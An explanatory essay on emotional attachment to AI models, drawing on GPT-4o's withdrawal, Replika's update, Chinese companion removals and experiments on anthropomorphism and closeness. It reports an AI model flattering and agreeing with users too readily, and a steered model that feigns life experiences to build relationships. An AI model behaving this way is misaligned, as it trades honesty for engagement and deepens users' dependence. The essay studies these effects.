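# Emotional attachment to AI models and how to judge a preference for one of them

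## What a preference for one AI model claims

Emotional attachment to an AI model is a bond between a user and one particular model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Attached users seek that model out, rely on it for support and feel distress when it is no longer available. They often also think it works better than its rivals, though many people think that about a model without being attached to it. So someone who says "I prefer model A" may be describing a feeling or making a claim about quality, and quite possibly doing both without noticing.

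Developers were slow to plan for people's attachment to AI models. OpenAI seems to have known about it but left it out of the plan for launching GPT-5. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed its older models from ChatGPT. After several days of complaints, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that people's attachment to specific models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes this remark and adds that the industry had mostly thought about new models in terms of test scores. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been tracking the attachment for about a year, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*. But he later told Platformer that the company had expected just about everyone to welcome the upgrade. He also said that few people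 have intense relationships with a model.

### Where a model gets its manner

A model is a fixed version of a trained AI system. The models discussed here are large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Training sets a model's weights, the very large set of internal numbers that determines those predictions.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how training turns a text predictor into something people can talk to. In pre-training, the model learns to continue documents of every sort, including novels, computer code and forum arguments. Continuing a story well requires some representation of what its characters want and how they talk, so the model learns to write in many voices. Then, in post-training, the developer gives it dialogues between a user and an AI helper and adjusts the weights to make the helper's replies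 more useful and accurate. On this account, post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model can already play. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, but it explains why a program trained on text seems to have a personality.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists three forms of this refining: training on hand-picked conversations, training against a written specification of good behavior, and reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a higher score for the kind of replies human raters liked. Companies make these choices differently, so their models have different characters. Lu and colleagues compared the internal activity of three models in their default state with patterns that stand for 240 character traits. Google's Gemma was close to "calm" and "methodical", Alibaba's Qwen to "pensive" and "educational", and Meta's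 Llama to "patient" and "diplomatic".

Developers create some of this deliberately through character training, the part of post-training that works on personality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from a request such as "answer like a tired employee", because character training changes the weights and so gives the model a stable manner from the start. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) calls it a critical part of post-training and notes that the resulting persona affects how intelligent a model seems, which is a reason for caution when choosing a model by how clever it sounds.

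The differences in manner that users notice are real. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five assistants had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The distinguishing patterns remained even after another model rewrote or translated the text. By late 2026, no special classifier was necessary. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed leading models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model wrote it, without giving a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. In their explanations, the models described each company's style in similar terms: GPT hedges and often uses aphorisms, Claude is dry and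 treats opponents charitably, and Gemini piles up adjectives and stock phrases.

Exact versions were harder to identify. Claude Fable 5.2, the best performer, named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. That doesn't show that successive versions write alike, because Fable 5.2 identified 64% of texts by three older models, and Desai and colleagues found that success depended on how long a model had been public. A person who has used one version daily for months has had the kind of exposure that Fable 5.2 lacked with the newer models. However, none of these experiments measured the quality of the texts, only whether their style could be recognized.

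### The model and the assistant around it

People almost always use a model through an assistant, a product that combines the model with instructions, memory, tools and an interface. Much of what a user likes may come from those other parts.

The instructions are the easiest to overlook. Before the user's first message, the company inserts a system prompt, a text that tells the model how to behave. Anthropic publishes the core of the system prompt for its Claude apps, and Willison (2026) compared two versions of it in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The newer version tells Claude to keep its answers brief and focused, and to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly". A user who loves Claude for getting to the point may be responding partly to these instructions, which Anthropic could remove at any time. Anthropic does not publish some other instructions,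 including those on memory and web search. Willison learned what they contain by asking Claude, so the details rest on the model's description of its own prompt.

Companies also change an assistant without changing the model's name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on January 22, 2026, the company updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. The same month, it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works before answering. That change accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting too, and OpenAI didn't restore it until February 4. For three and a half weeks, people who had chosen that setting got less thinking under the same label. Anyone who felt in January that the model had gotten worse might have noticed a real decline in the assistant that didn't come from a change in the model.

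Software can also switch models automatically. GPT-5 launched with a router, which decides which of several models should answer each message. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger thezvi collected dozens of early reactions and complained that it was often unclear whether people were judging GPT-5, the router or the separate "thinking" version. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted there, reported that the system treated a problem as easy about two-thirds of the time, and that a user asking "GPT-5" could get one of the best available models or one of the worst, even within a single conversation. Usage limits can also change which model answers. OpenAI says that since March 2026, paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking have been switched to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

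Anthropic tells users of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that when its safeguards block a request and a less capable model takes over, a notice appears and a label shows which model answered. But the selector stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation, so an inattentive user could use it for hours without noticing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the first release of Claude Fable 5, describes how even professional outside testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting that model or a lesser one under the same name.

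### Why companies replace and retire models

Companies release new models because they can make more capable ones, and they withdraw old ones mostly because of cost. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the expense and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. When OpenAI (2026) announced the withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose that model each day and that retiring it would free the company to improve the models most people use. That is still a lot of people, but such a small share of users is a weak reason to keep a service running.

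A preference for a particular model is usually short-lived, whether or not it is correct, because companies replace models quickly. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a help page for users about to lose a model, puts the usual time between a model's release and the announcement of its retirement at around a year. Companies seldom destroy the models they retire. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left developers' access unchanged for the time being, and Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists. Anthropic has also made one exception because of a model's character. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to Opus 3 after its formal retirement in January 2026, partly because so many people loved it. Most people's favorite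 models will not stay available in this way.

### Felt quality and measured quality

In ordinary talk about models, people mix up two kinds of quality. Felt quality is how good a model seems to the person using it, and measured quality is how well it does on a stated task by a criterion set before the result is known.

Companies work on both, and they know that one can improve without the other. OpenAI said its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant changed tone, relevance and conversational flow, which "don't always show up in benchmarks", the standard tests developers use to compare models. Anthropic concedes that some users find an old model especially useful or compelling even when its replacement is more capable.

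Felt quality is as real as measured quality. If a person spends three hours a day with an assistant, whether those hours are pleasant is a fact about that person's life. Measured quality is only as good as its criterion. Counting spelling errors shows which model leaves fewer of them, which may have little to do with whether an essay got better. People go wrong when they use felt quality as evidence of measured quality, as when someone notices that a model feels sharper and concludes, without checking, that it makes fewer mistakes.

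### Four claims in one sentence

"I prefer model A" can contain four different claims. They concern enjoyment, quality, fit and attachment, and each answers to different evidence.

**Enjoyment.** "I enjoy it more" is a claim about how using the model feels, and the speaker is close to being the final authority on that. The evidence is what people report while using each model and which one they open when both are available. People can still misremember how last month felt, or wrongly predict that they'd never get used to a rival. They may also be wrong about the cause, if what they enjoy comes from the system prompt or a personality setting and they could get it from another model.

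**Quality.** "It does the work better" is a claim about measured quality, and it can be false even when the speaker is sincere. Daily experience is some evidence, but the user knows which model is answering and seldom gives both the same job. Better evidence comes from giving both models identical tasks and judging the results by a rule chosen beforehand, preferably in a blind comparison, where the judge doesn't know which model produced which result.

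**Fit.** "It fits what I have built around it" describes instrumental dependency, which is reliance on a model that comes from having built one's work and habits around it. Among the complaints about GPT-5, Platformer distinguished people who had lost a workflow from people for whom the loss felt personal, and fit applies to the first group. The evidence for fit is a list of what would need rebuilding and an honest estimate of the hours. That estimate can easily be wrong. Anthropic advises users to let memory, past chats and saved instructions carry their preferences over to a new model, which may make switching less work than it looks. But that advice is about switching between Claude models, and less could well carry over to another company's product. Fit can also be a good reason to stay with the weaker model, if the gain from switching is smaller than the effort.

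A user who is attached to a model may say, "It matters to me as this particular companion." Tests of output can't refute that claim. If someone relies on a model for comfort and would grieve its loss, that remains true even when a rival scores higher. But the claim also assumes that the user has been talking to one particular model, which may be wrong. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model, meaning one that answers without first working through the problem at length. Some users who turned to a chosen companion in distress may therefore have got their answer from a different model. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued on their successors. A user attached to "the one I've been talking to" may be attached to a series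 of models, or to the history of the conversation.

An invented magazine editor can show how the four come apart. This editor has used model A for fourteen months to edit feature articles, has tried model B on a few afternoons, and tells colleagues that A is "just better". Pressed to say what that means, the invented editor writes four sentences:

1. I enjoy editing with model A more than editing with model B.
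2. Model A edits our articles better than model B does.
3. My saved instructions and working habits suit model A, and rebuilding them for model B would take me about two days.
4. Model A kept me company through a hard year, and I would miss it even if something else did the work as well.

Nobody can test the sentence about quality, which looks like the most factual of the four, until it specifies a task, a rival model, a criterion and a period. In the reactions that thezvi collected, one user wanted OpenAI's o3 for coding and GPT-4.5 for analyzing Lana Del Rey songs, so the better model depended on the task. Another stopped using GPT-5 in a coding program because the program's automatic choice of model delivered, by that user's estimate, 80% of the quality in a quarter of the time. That user thought GPT-5 did better work but chose on speed. The rival has to be a named version with known settings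 because a router or a thinking-time setting can change the result considerably. The period matters because companies keep changing their assistants, so a verdict from January may not hold in March.

Filling those gaps makes the invented editor's sentence about quality longer and much easier to refute: "On feature drafts of about 1,500 words, given the same written instruction, I would rather print model A's edit than model B's, counting any change to the author's meaning as a loss, with both assistants as their companies offer them this month." The editor also predicts that model A will win on about eight drafts in ten. If it wins only about half, the editor will have to withdraw the sentence about quality but can keep the other three.

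## What users reported when their model was changed or withdrawn

Most of what researchers know about attachment to AI models comes from times when a company changed or withdrew one, because large numbers of users then wrote about it in public. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case, which is slightly surprising because OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general-purpose assistant, not a companion.

### GPT-4o from its launch to late 2026

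OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model excluding the original, so people had time to get used to it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew the update a few days later. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign to save GPT-4o by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, a petition to keep the model available also began that month, four months before OpenAI first removed it.

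OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Many users demanded its return in Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit. Within days Altman restored it for paying subscribers, adding that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. OpenAI later explained that it had reversed the decision because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. These reasons concern how well the model suited users and how much they enjoyed it, and OpenAI did not mention grief in its explanation.

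The next dispute was about ChatGPT switching models in the middle of a conversation. On September 27, 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that it could do this when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Supporters of GPT-4o started another petition, asking OpenAI to stop passing off other models as the one they had selected.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Campaigners disputed its 0.1% figure for daily use, saying that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and that free users couldn't select it at all. This is a good objection to treating 0.1% as the share of users who liked GPT-4o best, but it is weaker against OpenAI's point, which was about how much the model was used.

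According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o a little longer, until April 3, in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a particular purpose. OpenAI gave everyone more warning of later retirements. In May 2026 it announced 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3, compared with about two weeks for GPT-4o and none in August 2025.

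Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets their own software send requests to a chosen model, but they can't get the version that most people lost. OpenAI removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's on February 17, 2026, and Wu notes that the company never released a permanent copy of it. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024, so a user who pays for API access gets an older GPT-4o without ChatGPT's instructions, memory and interface. OpenAI also scheduled the oldest version, from May 2024, for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and a thread on the OpenAI community forum from a week later gives January 14, 2027, as the date for GPT-4o itself. That date comes from the title a user gave the thread, which also complains about insufficient notice.

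The campaign was still going in October 2026, but its demands had shrunk. The original petition had 23,930 signatures by October 11. In February campaigners petitioned OpenAI to publish the model's weights for non-commercial research, so that others could preserve and study it, but only 472 people signed. On February 28 more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with placards and several hundred paper cranes. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, a public promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded.

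### What people wrote about losing GPT-4o

Platformer quotes a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes in August 2025. The user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Posts like this drew most of the attention. To find out how typical they were, several researchers collected posts and sorted them by content.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X. The posts used #keep4o, a hashtag devoted to saving GPT-4o, between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13% expressed instrumental dependency. One creative professional, for example, described GPT-4o as a business partner and its sudden removal as a huge blow. About 27% expressed relational attachment, Lai's term for treating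 the model as a friend, partner or unique companion. About 6% expressed both, so about two-thirds of the posts expressed neither.

People in the attached group often named their companion and thought of it as inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another mourned "Hugh" and regretted not being able to say goodbye. These users were attached to the companion rather than to ChatGPT, and to them a different model in the same app was not the same companion. Lai thinks this is why so few of them wrote about moving to another company's product.

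Others were angry at having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote, and called this a basic right. Lai searched each post for words about lost choice and, separately, for words about rights, to test whether the two went together. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Lai found no such link between lost choice and the language of friendship or grief.

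Lai's data can't establish the summary's claim that the removal of choice was a key catalyst of the protest, and the paper itself describes the result as an association. People who already think about software in terms of rights are probably quicker to call an update forced. The most striking figure, 51.6%, represents only 16 of 31 posts, and because accounts averaged almost four posts each, a few people could have written many of them.

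Wu had far more material, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Around 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes. Of these, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% cited the model's style or response quality, and 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. A post could count under two reasons, and most did. Practical help or a shared history of working together came up in 11%, which is lower than one might expect given how much of the public argument was about disrupted work.

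Many of those reasons are judgments of quality, and the posts aren't enough to confirm them. But the posts show that people expressed these judgments together with attachment. Of the posts that praised GPT-4o's style or responses, 42% also cited trust or relationship, and only about 11% gave no other reason.

Wu's percentages are rough because GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts. Wu has so far checked only its sorting of reasons, using 200 posts, five models and one human reader, and the agreement was moderate to good. Among posts with a specific demand, the main demands were for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46%) and for access to GPT-4o (42%).

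Language seems to make a difference too. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, 2025, and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers more often joked, insulted the company or criticized its policy. Naito attributes the gap to a difference between cultures that emphasize relationships and cultures that emphasize independence. That may be right, but the study didn't measure anyone's cultural outlook, and Japanese and English speakers who post on X may differ in other ways. Naito's figures are probably also somewhat high, because the sorting rules put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category. Lai's 27% and Naito's 38% both describe English posts from the same few days, so the choice of posts and definitions alone can change the figure by more than ten points.

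### When the updated companion seems to be someone else

An earlier case than GPT-4o was Replika, an app that offers a single AI companion, which about half of its users treat as a romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for all users worldwide. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. In late March the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

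Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared reactions to the Replika and ChatGPT updates in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that they classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two chatbots, written in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The larger rise for Replika makes sense because the app is meant for intimacy. Users in both groups said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

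An earlier paper on the Replika episode, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that posts in Replika forums rose from about 93 a day to about 374 after the update. Part of the rise in negative posts may therefore have come from unhappy people starting to post, rather than from regular posters becoming unhappy. The software that detected emotions also made mistakes. When the researchers read 100 posts it had labeled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 connected it to losing the companion. The update still seems to have caused the surge, because negative posts did not rise at the same time of year in 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

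Both studies searched posts for terms related to mental health, without diagnosing anyone, and their figures depend heavily on which posts they counted. In the 2026 study, about 20% of the Replika posts that expressed loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also used terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". In the 2024 paper, which counted all posts and used a different list of terms, the share rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%.

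De Freitas and colleagues use the term "identity discontinuity" for the sense that an updated companion is someone else. They borrow the idea from research on how people decide whether someone who has changed, such as a relative with dementia, is still the same person. In that research, changes in moral character and personality mattered more than lost memories. If people judge AI models the same way, moving their chat history to a successor, as OpenAI did, preserves the memories, which matter less to them than character and personality.

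Two surveys show how attached users can be to a companion before it changes. In the first, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated their companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. These users were unusual in that they felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. In the second, 120 users imagined losing various things they valued and rated how much they would mourn each one on a scale of 100. The average was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. They expected to be no more disappointed about losing Replika than about losing a favorite app or car, so Replika stood out because they would mourn it, not just be annoyed at losing a useful product.

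Two experiments then tested what kind of change matters. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, while others read that it was the same as before. Average expected mourning was 51 out of 100 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. An option to go back to the old version lowered mourning for the cold companion to 39 but raised it for the unchanged one to 16. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the offer made people wonder whether something had changed after all.

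The other experiment is more relevant to judging a preference, because its updates were improvements. Some of its 302 participants read that their companion now understood language much better and had lost nothing. They agreed that it had become more capable, yet their ratings of identity discontinuity averaged 46, compared with 18 for people who imagined no change. Their ratings of expected mourning averaged 21, compared with 14. A third group read that their companion could now talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with more than 600 of them. Their ratings averaged 57 for discontinuity and 40 for mourning. People can evidently accept that a model has improved and still feel that it is not quite the one they knew. Someone who says that a replacement "isn't the same" may therefore be right even if they have found no fault in its work.

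All these participants were predicting their feelings about an invented update, and people often predict their feelings badly. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbot relationships, cites some evidence from a real update, a survey of Replika users taken soon after the 2023 change. According to the review, users who saw a greater change in their companion's identity mourned more and reported worse well-being.

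Users' reactions also seem to depend on who ended the relationship and whether they think the change can be reversed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines posts about the end of relationships with chatbots in five Reddit communities. People who had ended the relationship themselves more often reached a sense of closure. Those who thought the change was reversible got stuck trying to repair their companion. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 may have had a similar effect on campaigners by showing them that protest could work.

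### The removal of custom companions in China

On July 15, 2026, the day new national rules on human-like AI services took effect in China, at least two major Chinese AI platforms removed the companions that users had built, each with its own personality, voice and relationship to the user. The rules prohibit services from inducing emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors. As with Replika, the loss to adult users followed a measure partly meant to protect children.

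冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) draws on interviews with more than ten of these users. One, a hotpot restaurant owner in Shandong, had first used AI for business advice when a chain opened next door. On the last evening, the owner told the companion to wait at home for dinner, and the app replied that the companion no longer existed. A graduate student had talked to a companion for 673 days but couldn't transfer the chats because another user had created the character. The student tried to rebuild it in a different app, but its replies there were incoherent.

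Other users did manage to move their companions to another system. One paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of essential memories and had a new version running within days. It no longer had a sense of time or seemed to have a life of its own, but the user was happy to have it back. Several others refused to try because they thought a companion with the same memories on a different system would not be the same one. Users facing much the same loss disagreed about whether their companion would still be the same after a move, so identity discontinuity doesn't depend only on how much the software has changed.

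Users' public statements in the campaign that followed may not reflect how attached they were. They filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer-protection sites, and many insisted that they were not emotionally dependent on their companions and were only defending their digital intellectual property. In interviews, several said that family or friends had reacted with contempt when they found out about the relationship. One person's mother thought it was a delusion.

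### How common attachment is

The posts described above come from people who chose to write about a loss, and researchers found many of them by searching for the protest hashtag #keep4o. Users who liked GPT-5, or never noticed the switch, had little reason to use it. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, an account of reactions on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, notes that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. The studies also leave out strongly attached users who don't post, such as the invented editor, who would miss model A but has never written about it.

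A share of posts also can't be read as a share of people, because Wu's accounts wrote about ten posts each on average and a very active minority may have written most of them. It is unclear whether public posts overstate or understate users' grief overall. Some writers exaggerate their grief for an audience, as Lai points out, but the Chinese campaigners had reasons to hide theirs. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than average, and doesn't know how much of the reaction comes from the apps' design and how much from users' own circumstances, such as having few friends offline.

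Surveys and usage data cover ordinary users better. A 2026 poll cited by Boles found that 27% of American adults use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of messages. Someone who sends fifty messages about spreadsheets and one about a breakup is part of the 27% but adds very little to the 1.9%.

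Neither figure measures attachment, since a person can ask a chatbot for dating advice without caring which model answers. In a survey of 1,000 chatbot users, a much higher share, 76%, had questionnaire scores indicating light to moderate dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists this result among studies of companion use. But "light" dependence could describe many people who use any convenient product daily, and the figure doesn't separate dependence on chatbots in general from a bond with one model.

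The closest we have to a count of people attached to a single model is still OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o. That figure includes people who chose it only because their work depended on it, and leaves out free users who would have chosen it if they could.

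## How attachment to a model forms

People can become attached to an AI model without meaning to. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analyzed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners. The interviewees had first used an assistant for things like job applications, work advice, writing or role-play, and none had intended to start a romance. Their relationships had lasted 9.9 months on average. Lee and colleagues recruited mainly through companion communities, so the interviews can't show how often such uses lead to attachment. The interviewees were also unusual in that eight of the 13 volunteered that they were neurodivergent, and about half described past trauma.

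Someone who starts using a model for a job application could come to treat it as a companion for several reasons. Some depend on the model writing like a person, while others would apply to any familiar tool.

### Attributing a mind to the model

In 2007 the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that people are more likely to see human qualities in something that isn't human when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they want to predict what the thing will do, or when they lack contact with other people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which summarizes the theory, notes that all three conditions vary between people and situations. A chatbot that writes fluently in the first person probably meets the first for nearly everyone.

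In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it conscious. But when asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it answered (23%). It seems that people can respond to a chatbot as someone without having decided that it is. One of Lee's interviewees loved an AI companion while knowing that it wasn't human and didn't love them back.

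The wish for company matters too. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. In the Replika group, people who said on the first day that they wanted someone to talk to tended to later attribute more of a mind to the chatbot (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness on the first day was almost uncorrelated with this (0.03). Both correlations come from the 78 people who finished the Replika task, and *The User-In-Context Framework* cites other work in which loneliness was associated with seeing chatbots as human. Some participants also attributed mental states to the word games.

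How people think of a chatbot affects what they do with it. In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, Guingrich described some early results from the trial. People who saw the companion as a tool asked it questions, and people who saw it as an extension of their own mind used it like a journal. Only those who saw it as a separate agent seemed to befriend it. Users can look for this in their own messages. Someone who apologizes to the model for a late reply, or blames a curt answer on its mood instead of the wording of the request, is already treating it as a separate agent.

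### Replies that invite confidences

People tend to grow closer as they tell each other more about themselves, on more subjects and in more personal detail. Psychologists call this account social penetration theory. Confiding in an assistant is easy because it answers within seconds at any hour and doesn't get bored.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested the theory on 492 German students. Each student answered a series of questions in writing and, after each answer, read a partner's answer to the same question. The partner's answers came from either real people or a language model playing invented students. After personal questions, students who believed their partner was human rated their closeness at 4.48 on a nine-step scale if the answers came from the model and 3.85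 if they came from a person. Telling students that the partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, but closeness still rose by about one step during the 15-minute exchange.

The partner's answers were written in advance, so the partner could not have been paying attention to what the student wrote. Closeness correlated with how much the partner disclosed (0.24), but not reliably with how much the student disclosed (0.12). This supports one half of the theory, that people warm to a partner who confides in them. It is weaker evidence about everyday assistants, which mostly don't share personal stories.

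The best evidence on the role of attentiveness comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people hold a short conversation about a personal problem with each of three versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Without knowing which was which, 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the affirming version. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

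In a separate three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt slightly more understood as the weeks went on, even though the chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations. This happened with both the neutral and the affirming versions, so affirmation can't be the whole cause. A user can check whether a model has become a confidant by recalling whom they told first about their last piece of important news. It has become one if they told the model first and would once have told a friend first.

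### A trial of relationship-seeking behavior

Researchers have long known that software can be designed to encourage a relationship. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard, from before large language models, in which deliberate relationship-building affected how much people liked and trusted a program and wanted to continue with it. In the most informative recent trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how "relationship-seeking" one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, was. They used the term for a model that joked, expressed emotion, claimed life experiences, confided in users and showed an interest in them.

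The researchers first found a pattern of the model's internal activity, *v*, that pushes its replies toward this behavior. Then, while the model was writing, they changed its activity *a* at one layer to *a* + λ*v*. The number λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and they used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A negative value makes the model colder and more formal than usual. Adjustments within this range had little effect on the model's abilities, and most scores on 12 standard tests stayed within 2–5% of the unadjusted model's.

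The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each to one dose, to personal or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful it was, which gave a measure of "liking". Once a week they also rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers treated as a measure of "wanting".

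| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference between the warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points |
| Likeable | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | +0.2 points (compatible with no difference) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |

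Liking and wanting then diverged. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, because they came to find the warm versions slightly less engaging and the cold ones more so. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warmer ones. For 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate is one more for every 11 when a warm version used for personal topics is compared with a cold one used for politics.

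Attachment did not always increase with warmth. Most of the effects peaked at a dose of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a dose of about 0.28. If so, ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the dose that produced the most attachment.

At the end, participants could leave immediately or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the model. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% stayed. Their odds of staying were twice those of people in a second trial who had talked to it only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. Overall, about the same share of participants said goodbye to the warm and cold versions.

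I put more weight on the differences between versions than on the growth over time. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so part of the rise may be a reaction to the ending. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week, but they rose in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. The two studies used different models, topics and questions, and it isn't clear which difference matters. The adjustment also made the model more likely to agree with users, so flattery may account for some of the effect.

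Anyone can make a rough version of this comparison by recording, for two weeks, how much they enjoyed each session and how strongly they wanted to open the next one. If the enjoyment falls while the urge stays the same or grows, how much they want the sessions no longer matches how much they like them.

### Memory and shared history

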